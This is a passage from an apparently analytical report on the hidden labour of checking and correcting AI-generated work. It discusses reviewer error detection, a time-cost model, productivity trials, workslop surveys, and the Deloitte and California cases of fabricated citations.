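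A real reviewer might do worse than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that sensitivity stays the same. Someone who has found nothing wrong in fifty summaries may stop opening the survey and then has only the prose to go by. The reviewer may also set the threshold for raising a query to suit themselves, since an unnecessary query annoys a colleague immediately and a missed error may never be discovered.

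The size of the effect is less certain for text. People searching a picture choose when to stop, so they can miss a rare target by stopping early. A reviewer who has to tick off forty statements one by one can't stop early in the same way, but may still tick a statement without checking it carefully. In a 2018 study closer to office work, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people handle emails of which 20, 5 or 1 per cent were malicious. People became worse at detecting the malicious emails as these became rarer. However, malicious emails often contain a strange address or request, whereas a reviewer may be able to spot a wrong percentage only by checking another document.

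Lee and See describe experiments on older machines in which people became poor at noticing a highly reliable machine's failures when they had other tasks to do, but caught almost all of them when watching the machine was their only task. A full-time reviewer may therefore be better at noticing rare errors than an employee who checks drafts between phone calls.

In most experiments on AI errors, the errors are too common to show whether reviewers miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. A proper test would give all reviewers the same wrong figures, mixed with many correct ones for some reviewers and few for others. It would also give everyone the source and record false alarms as well as misses. If the effect is as strong for text as it is for pictures, reviewers who check a good model's work will find a smaller share of its errors than participants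 do in experiments.

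## The work of checking and correcting a draft

A reviewer who finds the wrong damp figure may have spent half an hour looking for it, and still has to correct it. Correction labour is the time and effort people spend checking, repairing and rechecking AI-generated work, including checks that find no errors. A chatbot can write four paragraphs in ten seconds, so whether it saves time depends mostly on correction labour.

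### From claim to repair

Suppose the housing association's employee does check the summary before sending it. One sentence reads, "Damp affects 43 per cent of tenants, mostly in the north block, and is now the most common complaint." Checking and correcting this sentence takes five steps.

1. Reconstruct what the draft claims. This sentence makes three claims: how common damp is, where it occurs and how it ranks among complaints. Someone who had written the sentence would already know where each one came from.
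2. Decide what to check. The employee may remember that the north block has a damp problem and look up only the other two claims.
3. Find the evidence. The percentage is in a table, but the ranking requires a comparison of all the complaints in the survey.
4. Repair the error. Changing 43 to 34 takes seconds. But if 38 per cent of tenants complained about noise, damp is no longer the most common complaint, and a recommendation to tackle it first may need rewriting too.
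5. Recheck the page. An employee who asks the chatbot to rewrite the paragraph has to read all of it again, because the new version may contain new mistakes.

After the last step, the employee may have to return to the first. If one repair in three introduces a new error, each original error requires an average of 1.5 repairs (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on). Editing a single number by hand is less likely to introduce new errors than having the chatbot rewrite the paragraph.

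### When to stop checking

In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why this work is tiring. People usually know when something they are writing is good enough for its purpose. When they check a text, they don't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so it is much harder to tell when to stop.

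If a page has 40 statements, each 99 per cent likely to be right, an employee who checks the first 30 and finds them all correct still has about a 10 per cent chance of missing an error in the last ten. Even after checking all 40, the employee can't be sure that the page is sound, because it may leave out something important.

To decide whether to check the next statement, the employee needs to know roughly how likely it is to be wrong, and a chatbot's wording gives few clues. Feigh compares checking a chatbot's work to supervising a fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice.

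Someone checking a chatbot's draft also lacks the memory that comes from writing it. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remembered material they had produced themselves far better than material they had only read. An employee who had worked out the 34 per cent figure from the survey would probably notice if it appeared as 43 in the final version.

Staying motivated is also difficult, because a checker may spend an hour confirming that nothing was wrong, while a writer can see the page fill up. The employee also remains responsible for work that the software did, a mismatch that the engineer David Woods described in 1985.

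Some work is much easier to check than to produce. A programmer can run automatic tests in seconds on code that took hours to write. Feigh's argument applies best to work like the tenant summary, where a person has to compare each claim with a source.

### A simple cost model

A chatbot saves its user time when

prompting + reading + checking + P(error found) × repair < time to do the task unaided

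Repair here includes rechecking. The table gives invented figures, in minutes, for two examples. The first is the tenant summary. In the second, a housing officer who has handled a case for a year writes a reply to the tenant's legal complaint.

| | Survey summary | Reply to complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5 | 15 |
| Reading the draft | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 20 | 35 |
| P(error found) × repair | 45% × 20 = 9 | 80% × 25 = 20 |
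| Total with the chatbot | 39 | 75 |
| Unaided | 90 | 60 |
| Time saved | 51 | −15 |

The summary saves time because all the evidence is in one document and writing about it from scratch is slow. The officer could write the reply fairly quickly from memory, but using the chatbot means first explaining the history of the case, then checking dates in old emails and looking up every legal rule the draft mentions. A new colleague who would need three hours to write the reply might still save time with the draft, if they could check it as well as the officer can.

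So far the model counts only the errors that the user finds. Missed errors have an expected cost as well:

expected cost of missed errors = p × (1 − d) × L

Here p is the chance of an error anywhere in the draft, d is still the chance of catching it, and L is still the loss if it gets through. Suppose the chance of an error in the summary is 50 per cent, a proper check catches 90 per cent of errors and a single quick read 10 per cent, and a wrong figure that gets through causes the association four hours of extra work later. People also make mistakes when they write the summary unaided, so the table includes a 5 per cent chance of error in that case. The figures are again invented, and times are in minutes.

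| | Written unaided | Chatbot, checked | Chatbot, read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the employee spends | 90 | 39 | 11 |
| Expected cost of missed errors | 12 | 12 | 108 |
| Total | 102 | 51 | 119 |

The unchecked summary takes by far the least of the employee's own time, but the most time overall once missed errors are counted. If the chatbot made an error in only 5 per cent of its summaries, the time lost to missed errors in the last column would fall from 108 minutes to about 11, and reading the page once would become the fastest choice overall. Much of the disagreement about whether AI saves time is therefore about how often it is wrong on a particular task and how much time an error wastes.

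### When rejecting a figure means more work

The model treats the effort of checking and the effort of repair as separate, but people who expect a tedious repair may become less willing to find errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each paired with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand and included errors typical of language models.

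Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Some, chosen at random, also had to type in the right value for any figure they marked incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

People who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. They therefore accepted more wrong figures, which is overreliance. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent (p = 0.028), but this difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for factors such as age and time spent. Beck and colleagues call the avoidance of extra work "a weak tendency".

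The accuracy figures show how the two changes compare. If the share of wrong figures that people accepted rose by m percentage points and the share of right figures they accepted rose by a points, then with four wrong figures and three right ones:

change in accuracy = (3a − 4m) ÷ 7

For accuracy to rise by 2 percentage points, acceptance of correct figures must rise by about 4.7 points plus four-thirds of the rise in acceptance of wrong figures. The requirement therefore increased acceptance of correct figures more than acceptance of wrong ones. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a higher threshold for rejecting a figure than poorer judgement.

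One confusing table may explain part of the gain in accuracy. The figure from BlackBerry's report was right, but only 21 per cent of participants accepted it, because they had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see that it was right. Anything that made people accept more figures would have improved their score on that table. Accepting more figures could do harm at work, where an error in a published report may matter far more than an unnecessary query.

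The experiment also shows that checking can be hard even with the source on the screen. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure. The 43 for 34 in the tenant summary is the easiest kind of error to catch, yet participants missed nearly one in five of these. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, so the 20 minutes of checking in the illustration would cover about 25 figures.

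These scores measure only whether people noticed an error, so someone who replaced a wrong figure with another wrong one still got credit. A reviewed draft can therefore contain more errors than readers would expect from the detection rate.

Participants' attitude to AI, measured a week earlier for 1,230 of them, predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants more sceptical of AI and automation were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. Their scepticism helped because four of the seven figures were wrong, and it would help less with a more accurate AI.

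Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of 75 pence to the most accurate 10 per cent of participants, but it had no consistent effect. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who received rewards and immediate feedback followed far fewer wrong answers. The results may differ because Beck and colleagues offered a small bonus that most people could not win, and gave no feedback. They also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best.

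People judged the later figures in much the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong. The study had no group that extracted the figures without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions saved time or improved accuracy. Beck and colleagues recommend, but did not test, having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging creates no extra work for the person who does it.

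### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured the whole process from prompt to finished work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 software developers to list real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it worked with the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is the percentage change in average time:

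S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, developers had expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed 80, but the measured effect implies 119.

The recorded times included changes that developers made after a colleague reviewed their code, so the trial counted much of the correction work that a test of drafting speed would miss. The developers worked on large projects that they knew well and that had strict standards. In the cost model, these developers resemble the housing officer, who writes quickly unaided and has a lot to check. Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They caution that the result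 does not show that AI is useless in other settings or that later tools would have the same effect.

The more lasting finding may be that developers misjudged how AI affected their time. They thought it had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had added about that much. Survey respondents' estimates of how much time AI saves them could be wrong in the same way.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval −38 to +9 per cent) and 4 per cent less for the 47 new recruits (−15 to +9 per cent). Both intervals include zero.

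METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others started an unrelated task while the AI was working, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

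An outside analysis of METR's data found some support for this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across all tasks and 12 per cent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, so the tasks they withheld were probably ones where it would have helped more than average.

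### Tasks on which AI saved time

Other experiments have found large time savings. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and brief reports. Those who could use ChatGPT needed about 40 per cent less time, and evaluators rated their work about 18 per cent higher in quality. With ChatGPT, participants spent less of their time on rough drafts and more on generating ideas and editing.

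Becker and colleagues cite two earlier programming experiments in which AI cut the time needed by 56 and 21 per cent. In the experiment with the 56 per cent reduction, programmers built a basic web server that had to pass a set of automatic tests, which they could see. Such tests let programmers check code with almost no effort. The task also resembled many examples in the text that models learn from, so the AI probably made fewer mistakes than it would on an unfamiliar project.

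These results are compatible with those of METR's first trial because the tasks differed in nearly every term of the cost model. A short press release has few facts to check and no existing text to match, while a change to a program with a million lines of code can break something far from the edited line.

Newer models have probably reduced correction labour on many tasks, though few trials measure it directly. A pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight hours. The pilot compared only the two models, so it can't show how using either compares with working without AI. The task was also easy to check, because it only required timing the script.

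Companies can lose some of the time saved on a draft before the product is finished. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing firms that already had the tools with those that did not yet. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks by themselves, code reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

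*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a similar pattern in data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster. Growth rates alone do not show that the added review time and bugs outweighed the gains. A developer whose code review doubles from one hour a week to two still saves time overall if they save five hours elsewhere.

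### Where the effort goes

Even when AI saves time overall, people spend the remaining time differently. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Participants reported that their critical thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. The survey relied on participants' own accounts of their thinking and did not measure errors in their work.

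A Gallup poll fits the idea that effort has moved from writing to checking. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI, but that most notice no change in mental effort. An employee who writes less and checks more could well report both.

For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft Research Africa interviewed 27 workers from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. They found that drafting was rarely the hard part and that most of the important work went into making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, which they call "release work".

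Workers checked drafts against their profession's standards before the drafts left the office. When a chatbot's references were useless, they searched for real sources that supported the same points. They also judged some work too risky to give to AI at all.

Many drafts also did not fit local conditions. Chatbots lacked information about local institutions and regulations, handled local languages and accents poorly, and produced unconvincing images of African people and places. Workers rewrote the text in their own voice, gave the chatbot more detailed instructions, added facts from local sources, or tried a different tool. Sometimes they gave up because fixing the draft would have taken more effort than it was worth.

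Drafts that don't fit the local context add work, and a fact-check may not catch the problem, since a letter can be wrong for a client in Kano even if every sentence is true. Abdulhamid and colleagues did not measure how long checking and correcting took. Their interviews date from July to October 2023, and newer models probably contain more information about both countries. But workers would still have to decide whether a draft is safe to send, because they answer to the client.

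### What workers say about correction time

Several companies have asked employees how long they spend correcting AI output. The best-known figure comes from Workday, which sells HR and finance software and surveyed 3,200 employees in November 2025. According to Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more* (2026), 85 per cent said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but about 37 per cent of the time saved went on rework. For those employees, that would be 0.4 to 2.6 hours a week, so they would keep most of the saving.

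It is unclear what employees included in these hours. Quartz quotes Workday's definition of the lost time as "correcting, clarifying, or rewriting low-quality AI-generated content", whereas Axios also includes verifying output, which takes time even when the output is good. Some employees may already have subtracted correction time when they estimated how many hours AI saves them. Deducting 37 per cent from their estimates would then count the corrections twice.

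Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, surveyed more than 1,100 people in the United States who use AI at work. Respondents spend more than half a working day each week revising, correcting or redoing AI output, according to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*. Even so, 92 per cent said AI makes them more productive, and only 2 per cent said they never need to revise what it produces.

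More correction time does not necessarily mean that AI is less useful. In Zapier's survey, employees without AI training spent less time on clean-up than trained employees, but fewer of them said AI helped (69 per cent, compared with 94 per cent). Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports a similar result from Tech.co's survey of small and medium-sized businesses, in which those that spent the most time reworking AI output were more likely to report higher productivity gains. People who use AI for more of their work have more to correct and more to gain. Some of those who spend little time on corrections may be sending out work with errors in it.

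The headline of Cawley's October 2026 TechRadar story, *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, would mean more than 20 hours of corrections in a 40-hour week. Zapier's average is probably closer to four or five hours, and Workday's figures imply fewer than three for most employees.

All these surveys depend on people's estimates of time, which METR's first trial showed can be badly wrong. METR's own survey, which asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work, has the same weakness (METR, 2026). Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason may be that people use AI for tasks that it speeds up but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for a project that doesn't need one. METR's own employees,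 who know how wrong the estimates in the first trial were, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has a better sample of ordinary workers. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed adults in the United States in July 2026, using a panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited from randomly chosen addresses, so people could not sign up just because they had strong views on AI. Respondents described how they use AI for ten common work tasks. They used 66 per cent of AI outputs with minor edits or none, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5 per cent.

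Respondents said tasks took less time than before in 37 per cent of cases when AI did part of the task, and in 53 per cent when it did most or all of it. About one AI-assisted task in six took longer than before, possibly because some people used the tools to do more or better work.

Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited an output and whether they saved time. Editing is only part of the work of correcting a draft. An employee who spends 20 minutes checking a summary against the survey and finds nothing wrong would report no edits, just like an employee who sends it on unread.

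## When flawed AI-generated work reaches colleagues and clients

The cost model uses invented figures. In it, the housing association's employee spends 39 minutes on the tenant summary if they check it and 11 if they only read it once, so skipping the check saves them 28 minutes. The recipient then has to check the summary or risk using a wrong figure, and the same check usually takes them longer than it would have taken the employee.

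The employee knows what they asked the chatbot to do, which files it had and which statements they added themselves, but a board member has only the page. To check the 43 per cent figure, the board member has to find its source, get the survey and learn how it counted tenants. If the summary recommends starting with the north block, the board member can't tell whether the idea came from the survey, the employee or the chatbot. If all eight board members check the page, each of them has to repeat the same work.

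This problem is older than chatbots. In 1994, the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin pointed out that software for groups often gives one person the benefit and another the extra work. Shared calendars helped managers arrange meetings, for example, but their staff had to keep the calendars up to date.

*AI Debt* (2026) proposes the term "AI debt" for the accumulated obligation to fix AI-generated work that people produced faster than they checked it. The term adapts "technical debt", which programmers use for the extra work that hurried code causes later. AI debt has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but somebody other than the debtor often has to do the work. In the example, the principal is the check that the employee skipped. The interest is the extra work that builds up once the wrong figure is in a grant application, and this work falls to the board member who has to write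 to the funder.

The comparison with debt is imperfect, because a borrower always owes the principal. If the page has no errors and nobody else checks it, the employee has saved those 28 minutes for good. The size of the debt therefore depends on how often unchecked work is wrong. *AI Debt* offers a framework for this debt but does not measure it.

### The workslop survey

BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab produced the best-known estimate of what this work costs. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance the task. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40 per cent had received workslop in the past month, and that they spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. BetterUp estimates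 the loss at $186 a month per affected employee, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

A second BetterUp article, *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, gives slightly different figures of 1,004 respondents and 1 hour and 51 minutes. They probably come from an earlier stage of the same survey, which *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* (Nolan, 2025) describes as ongoing. The BetterUp article also reports that 54 per cent of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5 per cent of non-managers, and that 53 per cent of respondents admitted that some of the work they send may be workslop.

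The same article gives the $186 as a cost "per employee", as do several news reports. That can't be right, because a loss of $186 a month for each of 10,000 employees would come to $22.3 million a year. The published total makes sense only if the cost applies to the 40 per cent who received workslop:

$186 × 12 × 10,000 × 0.4 = $8.9 million

Averaged over everyone in the organisation, the loss is about $74 a month.

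A larger correction is that, by their own estimates, respondents would have spent about 96 minutes of the 1 hour and 56 minutes on the same piece of work even if the sender had not used AI. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that the sender's use of AI added about 20 minutes. That is about a sixth of the total.

| | Per affected worker, per month | Per employee, per month | Organisation of 10,000, per year |
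|---|---|---|---|
| All time spent on workslop | $186 | $74 | $8.9 million |
| Time added by the sender's use of AI | $32 | $13 | $1.5 million |

Even the lower row leaves out the time that senders save. In the cost model, using the chatbot and reading the summary once saves the employee 79 minutes over writing it unaided. If one colleague spends an extra 20 minutes on it, the association still saves 59 minutes, although the colleague is worse off. If four colleagues each spend an extra 20 minutes, the saving is gone. A poor draft may therefore save an organisation time if it goes to one person, but it wastes time if it goes to a whole department.

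BetterUp calls its $9 million estimate "a floor, not a ceiling" because it excludes the costs of damaged relationships and of staff leaving. Those costs may be real, but the 20-minute comparison suggests the estimate is too high for the costs it does include.

### How far to trust the figures

The respondents estimated all these times from memory. The 20-minute estimate is particularly uncertain because they had to imagine how long they would have spent on a document that nobody wrote. It also depends on how well the sender writes without help. Ninety-six minutes is a long time to spend on an ordinary memo, so respondents may have been thinking of large pieces of work or of colleagues whose drafts always need a lot of fixing.

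Respondents also had to guess whether AI had produced the work. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that the survey defined workslop for them without using the word. The definition covers only AI-generated content, and senders often hide their use of AI. In the Melbourne survey, 61 per cent of employees who used AI had avoided revealing it (Lockey and Gillespie, *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, 2025). *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who edit AI-generated text to look like human effort, even adding deliberate mistakes.

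These guesses probably make AI look worse than it is. A recipient may count a padded report as workslop even if a colleague wrote it without AI, and may never learn that an excellent report came from a chatbot. The survey also gives no comparable figure for poor work produced without AI, so it can't show how much of the problem is new.

BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary of the survey, it names team trust and a confident attitude to AI as the two factors that predict less workslop, says that "neither comes from a better AI tool", and recommends its own coaching platform. It credits team trust with a 61 per cent reduction in workslop, but this is a correlation, and teams whose members trust one another may simply have more competent members. Stanford's involvement makes the survey more credible as research, but the findings still depend on how accurate the respondents'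 estimates are.

A later paper by Liebscher and colleagues reports similar results from a survey of US desk workers. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent had received workslop, and they estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month on it. If AI accounts for a sixth of that time, it adds about 35 minutes a month.

### What recipients object to

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees. In one open question, the researchers asked employees what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Two of the researchers and three AI models sorted the answers into themes.

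In 187 answers (18.9 per cent), respondents said that senders had shifted work onto recipients. The percentage implies that about 990 people answered the question. Some had to check claims or read through unnecessary text. Others had asked a colleague a question and received a chatbot's answer, which they could have got themselves. One respondent objected to doing "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it".

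Respondents were asked for opinions about good and bad practice, so the 18.9 per cent does not measure how many employees this has happened to. Someone who receives unchecked drafts every week might have written about confidentiality instead. All the respondents worked for one technology company, where AI use is routine. Their answers are better evidence of how the burden passes from one person to another than of how often this happens.

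By far the most common expectation, in 63.6 per cent of answers, was that senders should read and verify their work before passing it on. Fourteen people complained about AI-generated documents labelled with a request to verify them, because the recipient then has to do the checking that the sender skipped. Such a label does at least warn the recipient. Another respondent worried more about polished drafts without one, in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

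### An international figure and its source

On 3 November 2026 the Israeli news site Walla reported an international study in which about 66 per cent of workers had to spend extra time checking colleagues' poor AI output. Walla's article, *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* ("Did AI save you time?", 2026), very probably describes GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), which reports the same percentage for the same complaint. GoTo, which sells communications and IT software, surveyed 1,250 knowledge workers and 1,250 IT decision-makers in ten countries between November 2025 and January 2026.

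In GoTo's survey, however, the 66 per cent covers only employees who review AI-generated work by colleagues or people they manage. These reviewers make up 59 per cent of the employees surveyed, so about 39 per cent of all those surveyed (0.59 × 0.66) said that such reviews create more work for them. The 66 per cent in the Melbourne survey is instead the share of employees who had used AI output without evaluating it.

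Another of GoTo's figures has also been reported without its context. Among the reviewers, 77 per cent, or about 45 per cent of all employees, said that AI-generated work takes more time to review than human work. Fortune (2026) and a caption in GoTo's own report both give the 77 per cent figure without mentioning that it applies only to reviewers.

GoTo did not measure how much extra time the reviews take. Its respondents also said that AI saves them an average of 2.3 hours a day. Both answers can be true, since the same person can save time on their own drafts and lose some of it reviewing other people's.

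### Deloitte's report and a California appeal

Two cases from 2025 show what went wrong in particular documents, which surveys rarely do. Neither case has a full record of the losses the mistakes caused.

The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the Australian government's use of automated penalties in the welfare system. Its report cost about A$440,000, and the government published it that July. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book under a colleague's name. The Associated Press reported in October that Rudge was suspicious immediately because the title was far outside the colleague's field, and went on to find up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment.

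Deloitte formally apologised, agreed to return the last instalment of its fee and supplied a corrected report, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The government department said that the recommendations had not changed. Neither side published how many hours the corrections took, and the refund is a poor measure of that time because it is only part of the original price. Rudge, who was neither the author nor the client, did the work of finding the errors.

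The California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, began as an employment dispute. The plaintiff's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that he had drafted his briefs himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and then checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He had not read the final text before filing it. In September 2025, the court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from other cases in the opening brief were false.

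The court fined the lawyer $10,000. It awarded nothing to the other side, whose lawyers had not reported the false quotations and apparently learned of them from the court. The judges and their staff therefore did the checking that both sides' lawyers had failed to do. If it takes ten minutes to look up a case and search it for a quotation, checking 23 quotations takes almost four hours, not counting the time to write an order or hold a hearing. The fine was meant to punish and deter, so it does not show what this work cost.

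By his own account, the lawyer could have found the problem more easily than anyone else. He still had his draft from before he used ChatGPT, and comparing the two versions would have shown him what the software had changed. The court had only the finished brief, so it had to look up the quotations. In the Deloitte case, the error that exposed the others was obvious to a colleague of the supposed author, but most readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

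Some organisations now pay outsiders to make such repairs. Nolan mentions freelancers who clean up AI-generated text, code and images, often at premium rates. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports rising demand for this work on freelance marketplaces. Freelancers' invoices record the cost of these repairs, which goes unrecorded when an employee quietly fixes a colleague's draft.

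### Damage to the sender's reputation

Poor work can later damage the sender's reputation. The table shows how recipients in BetterUp's survey said workslop had changed their view of the sender.

| Recipients' view of the sender | Share of recipients |
|---|---|
| Less creative | 54% |
| Less capable | 50% |
| Less reliable | 49% |
| Less trustworthy | 42% |
| Less intelligent | 37% |
| Would not want to work with them again | 32% |

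Poor work lowers people's opinion of a colleague whether or not AI produced it, so AI may not be responsible for all of this. But using AI can itself harm a sender's reputation. Choudhuri and colleagues cite two papers from 2025. One found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI, and the other found that people judged AI users to be less competent. Employees therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI even when the work is good, and recipients then look for signs of it in the text. In the Microsoft survey, 76 people treated stock phrases or formatting, such as long dashes, as evidence that nobody had reviewed a document, so a careful writer who likes long dashes may lose trust unfairly.

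Lost trust also leads to more checking. One Microsoft employee wrote of receiving such work, "I'll be on guard for any future work from that person". If a manager starts spending 20 minutes checking each document from an employee who once sent a bad one, checking ten documents will take more than three hours, even if all ten are fine.

Senders have some reason to review their work even though someone else has to deal with the errors, because errors can damage the sender's reputation. However, this happens only if recipients notice them. Recipients will notice a rambling memo the same day, but they may never notice that a neat page has 43 where it should have 34. Concern for reputation therefore probably discourages obviously poor work more than plausible errors.

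### Is AI the cause?

Some people see workslop as ordinary poor work caused by bad management. Employees padded reports and copied old slides long before chatbots. BetterUp itself attributes the problem to "organizational design, not individual laziness" and reports that 41 per cent of employees have leaders who encouraged AI use without explaining how or why. Liebscher told Jacobs that indiscriminate encouragement is one of the strongest predictors of who produces workslop. Lockey and Gillespie likewise argue that workslop comes from how people use AI and is not inevitable.

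GoTo's survey also suggests that employees are responding to pressure. Sixty per cent said they felt pressured to use AI to be more productive, and 47 per cent said AI use counts in their performance reviews. Forty-three per cent had used AI-generated content that they suspected was of low quality or contained errors. Forty-two per cent would rather risk mistakes with AI than seem slow or replaceable. If a manager counts documents but never reads them, it is sensible for an employee to skip checking them, whether or not the employee uses a chatbot.

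The 20-minute estimate also supports this view because it implies that most of the time recipients spend on a bad document isn't due to AI. But the estimate compares individual documents, so it can't show whether AI has increased the number of bad ones. Padding a report by hand takes an afternoon, which limits how many an employee can send. A chatbot removes that limit, and its polished writing hides the employee's lack of care.

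Bad management can therefore explain why people send poor work, while AI makes that work easier to produce and harder to recognise. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to measure rework in the same organisations before and after they adopted AI. Chen and Stratton's comparison of software firms came close to this. It found extra review and revision after firms adopted AI agents, which suggests that AI itself adds to the problem, at least in programming. No comparable data exist for memos, slides and reports, where office workers most often complain of workslop.

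## What reduces overreliance

When users catch a chatbot's errors before passing its work on, other people have less to correct. Researchers have proposed several ways to help users do this, including plainer wording, several answers instead of one, easier checking, and prompts that make people think before they accept an answer.

A remedy can reduce overreliance just by making people reject more statements, including correct ones. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 statements, 950 of them correct. If a warning cuts overreliance from 80 to 60 per cent, people reject 10 more of the 50 wrong statements. If it also raises underreliance from 5 to 10 per cent, they reject about 48 more of the correct ones. The warning may still be worth using for a grant application, but not for an internal note.

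### Making the wording less human-like

The most direct response to human-like cues is to remove them. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, listed 28 types of edit people make to do this. They drew some from earlier research and others from asking 350 people in the United States to rewrite chatbot replies to sound less human. Participants deleted "I think", expressions of sympathy and questions about the user's views. One changed "I'm ready!" to "Prepared for input."

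The researchers did not test whether any of these edits changes how much people rely on a chatbot. Of the 11 papers in their review that proposed changes to a system's wording, only five tested whether the changes made the system seem less human.

Experiments that added cues suggest what removing them might do. Greetings barely raised reliance in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, so deleting phrases like "Happy to help!" would probably do little to reduce it. Removing praise and emojis might do more, but it could also make people reject more right answers, because in Yazan and colleagues' experiment these cues increased acceptance of right and wrong answers by nearly the same amount.

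Some edits could even increase overreliance. Several participants removed expressions of doubt because they thought these sounded human, turning a string of guesses about popular dogs ("Maybe corgi?") into a definite statement. Since hedges make readers more cautious, the edited reply may seem less human but more reliable. Participants also corrected spelling and factual mistakes because they saw making mistakes as human. Correcting the facts helps everyone, but if only the spelling is fixed, readers lose a reason to be suspicious.

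Telling users that they are talking to a machine can also go wrong. One participant edited a chatbot's claim that it was a teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say that it was "a young AI" in those years, which still implies that the software had a childhood. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the effect of an edit depends on its exact wording and the context.

### Showing several answers

A chatbot usually gives one answer, although the same model might answer differently if the user asked again, because the software picks each token with some randomness, or stochasticity. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether people would trust a model less, and see it as less human, if they saw this variation.

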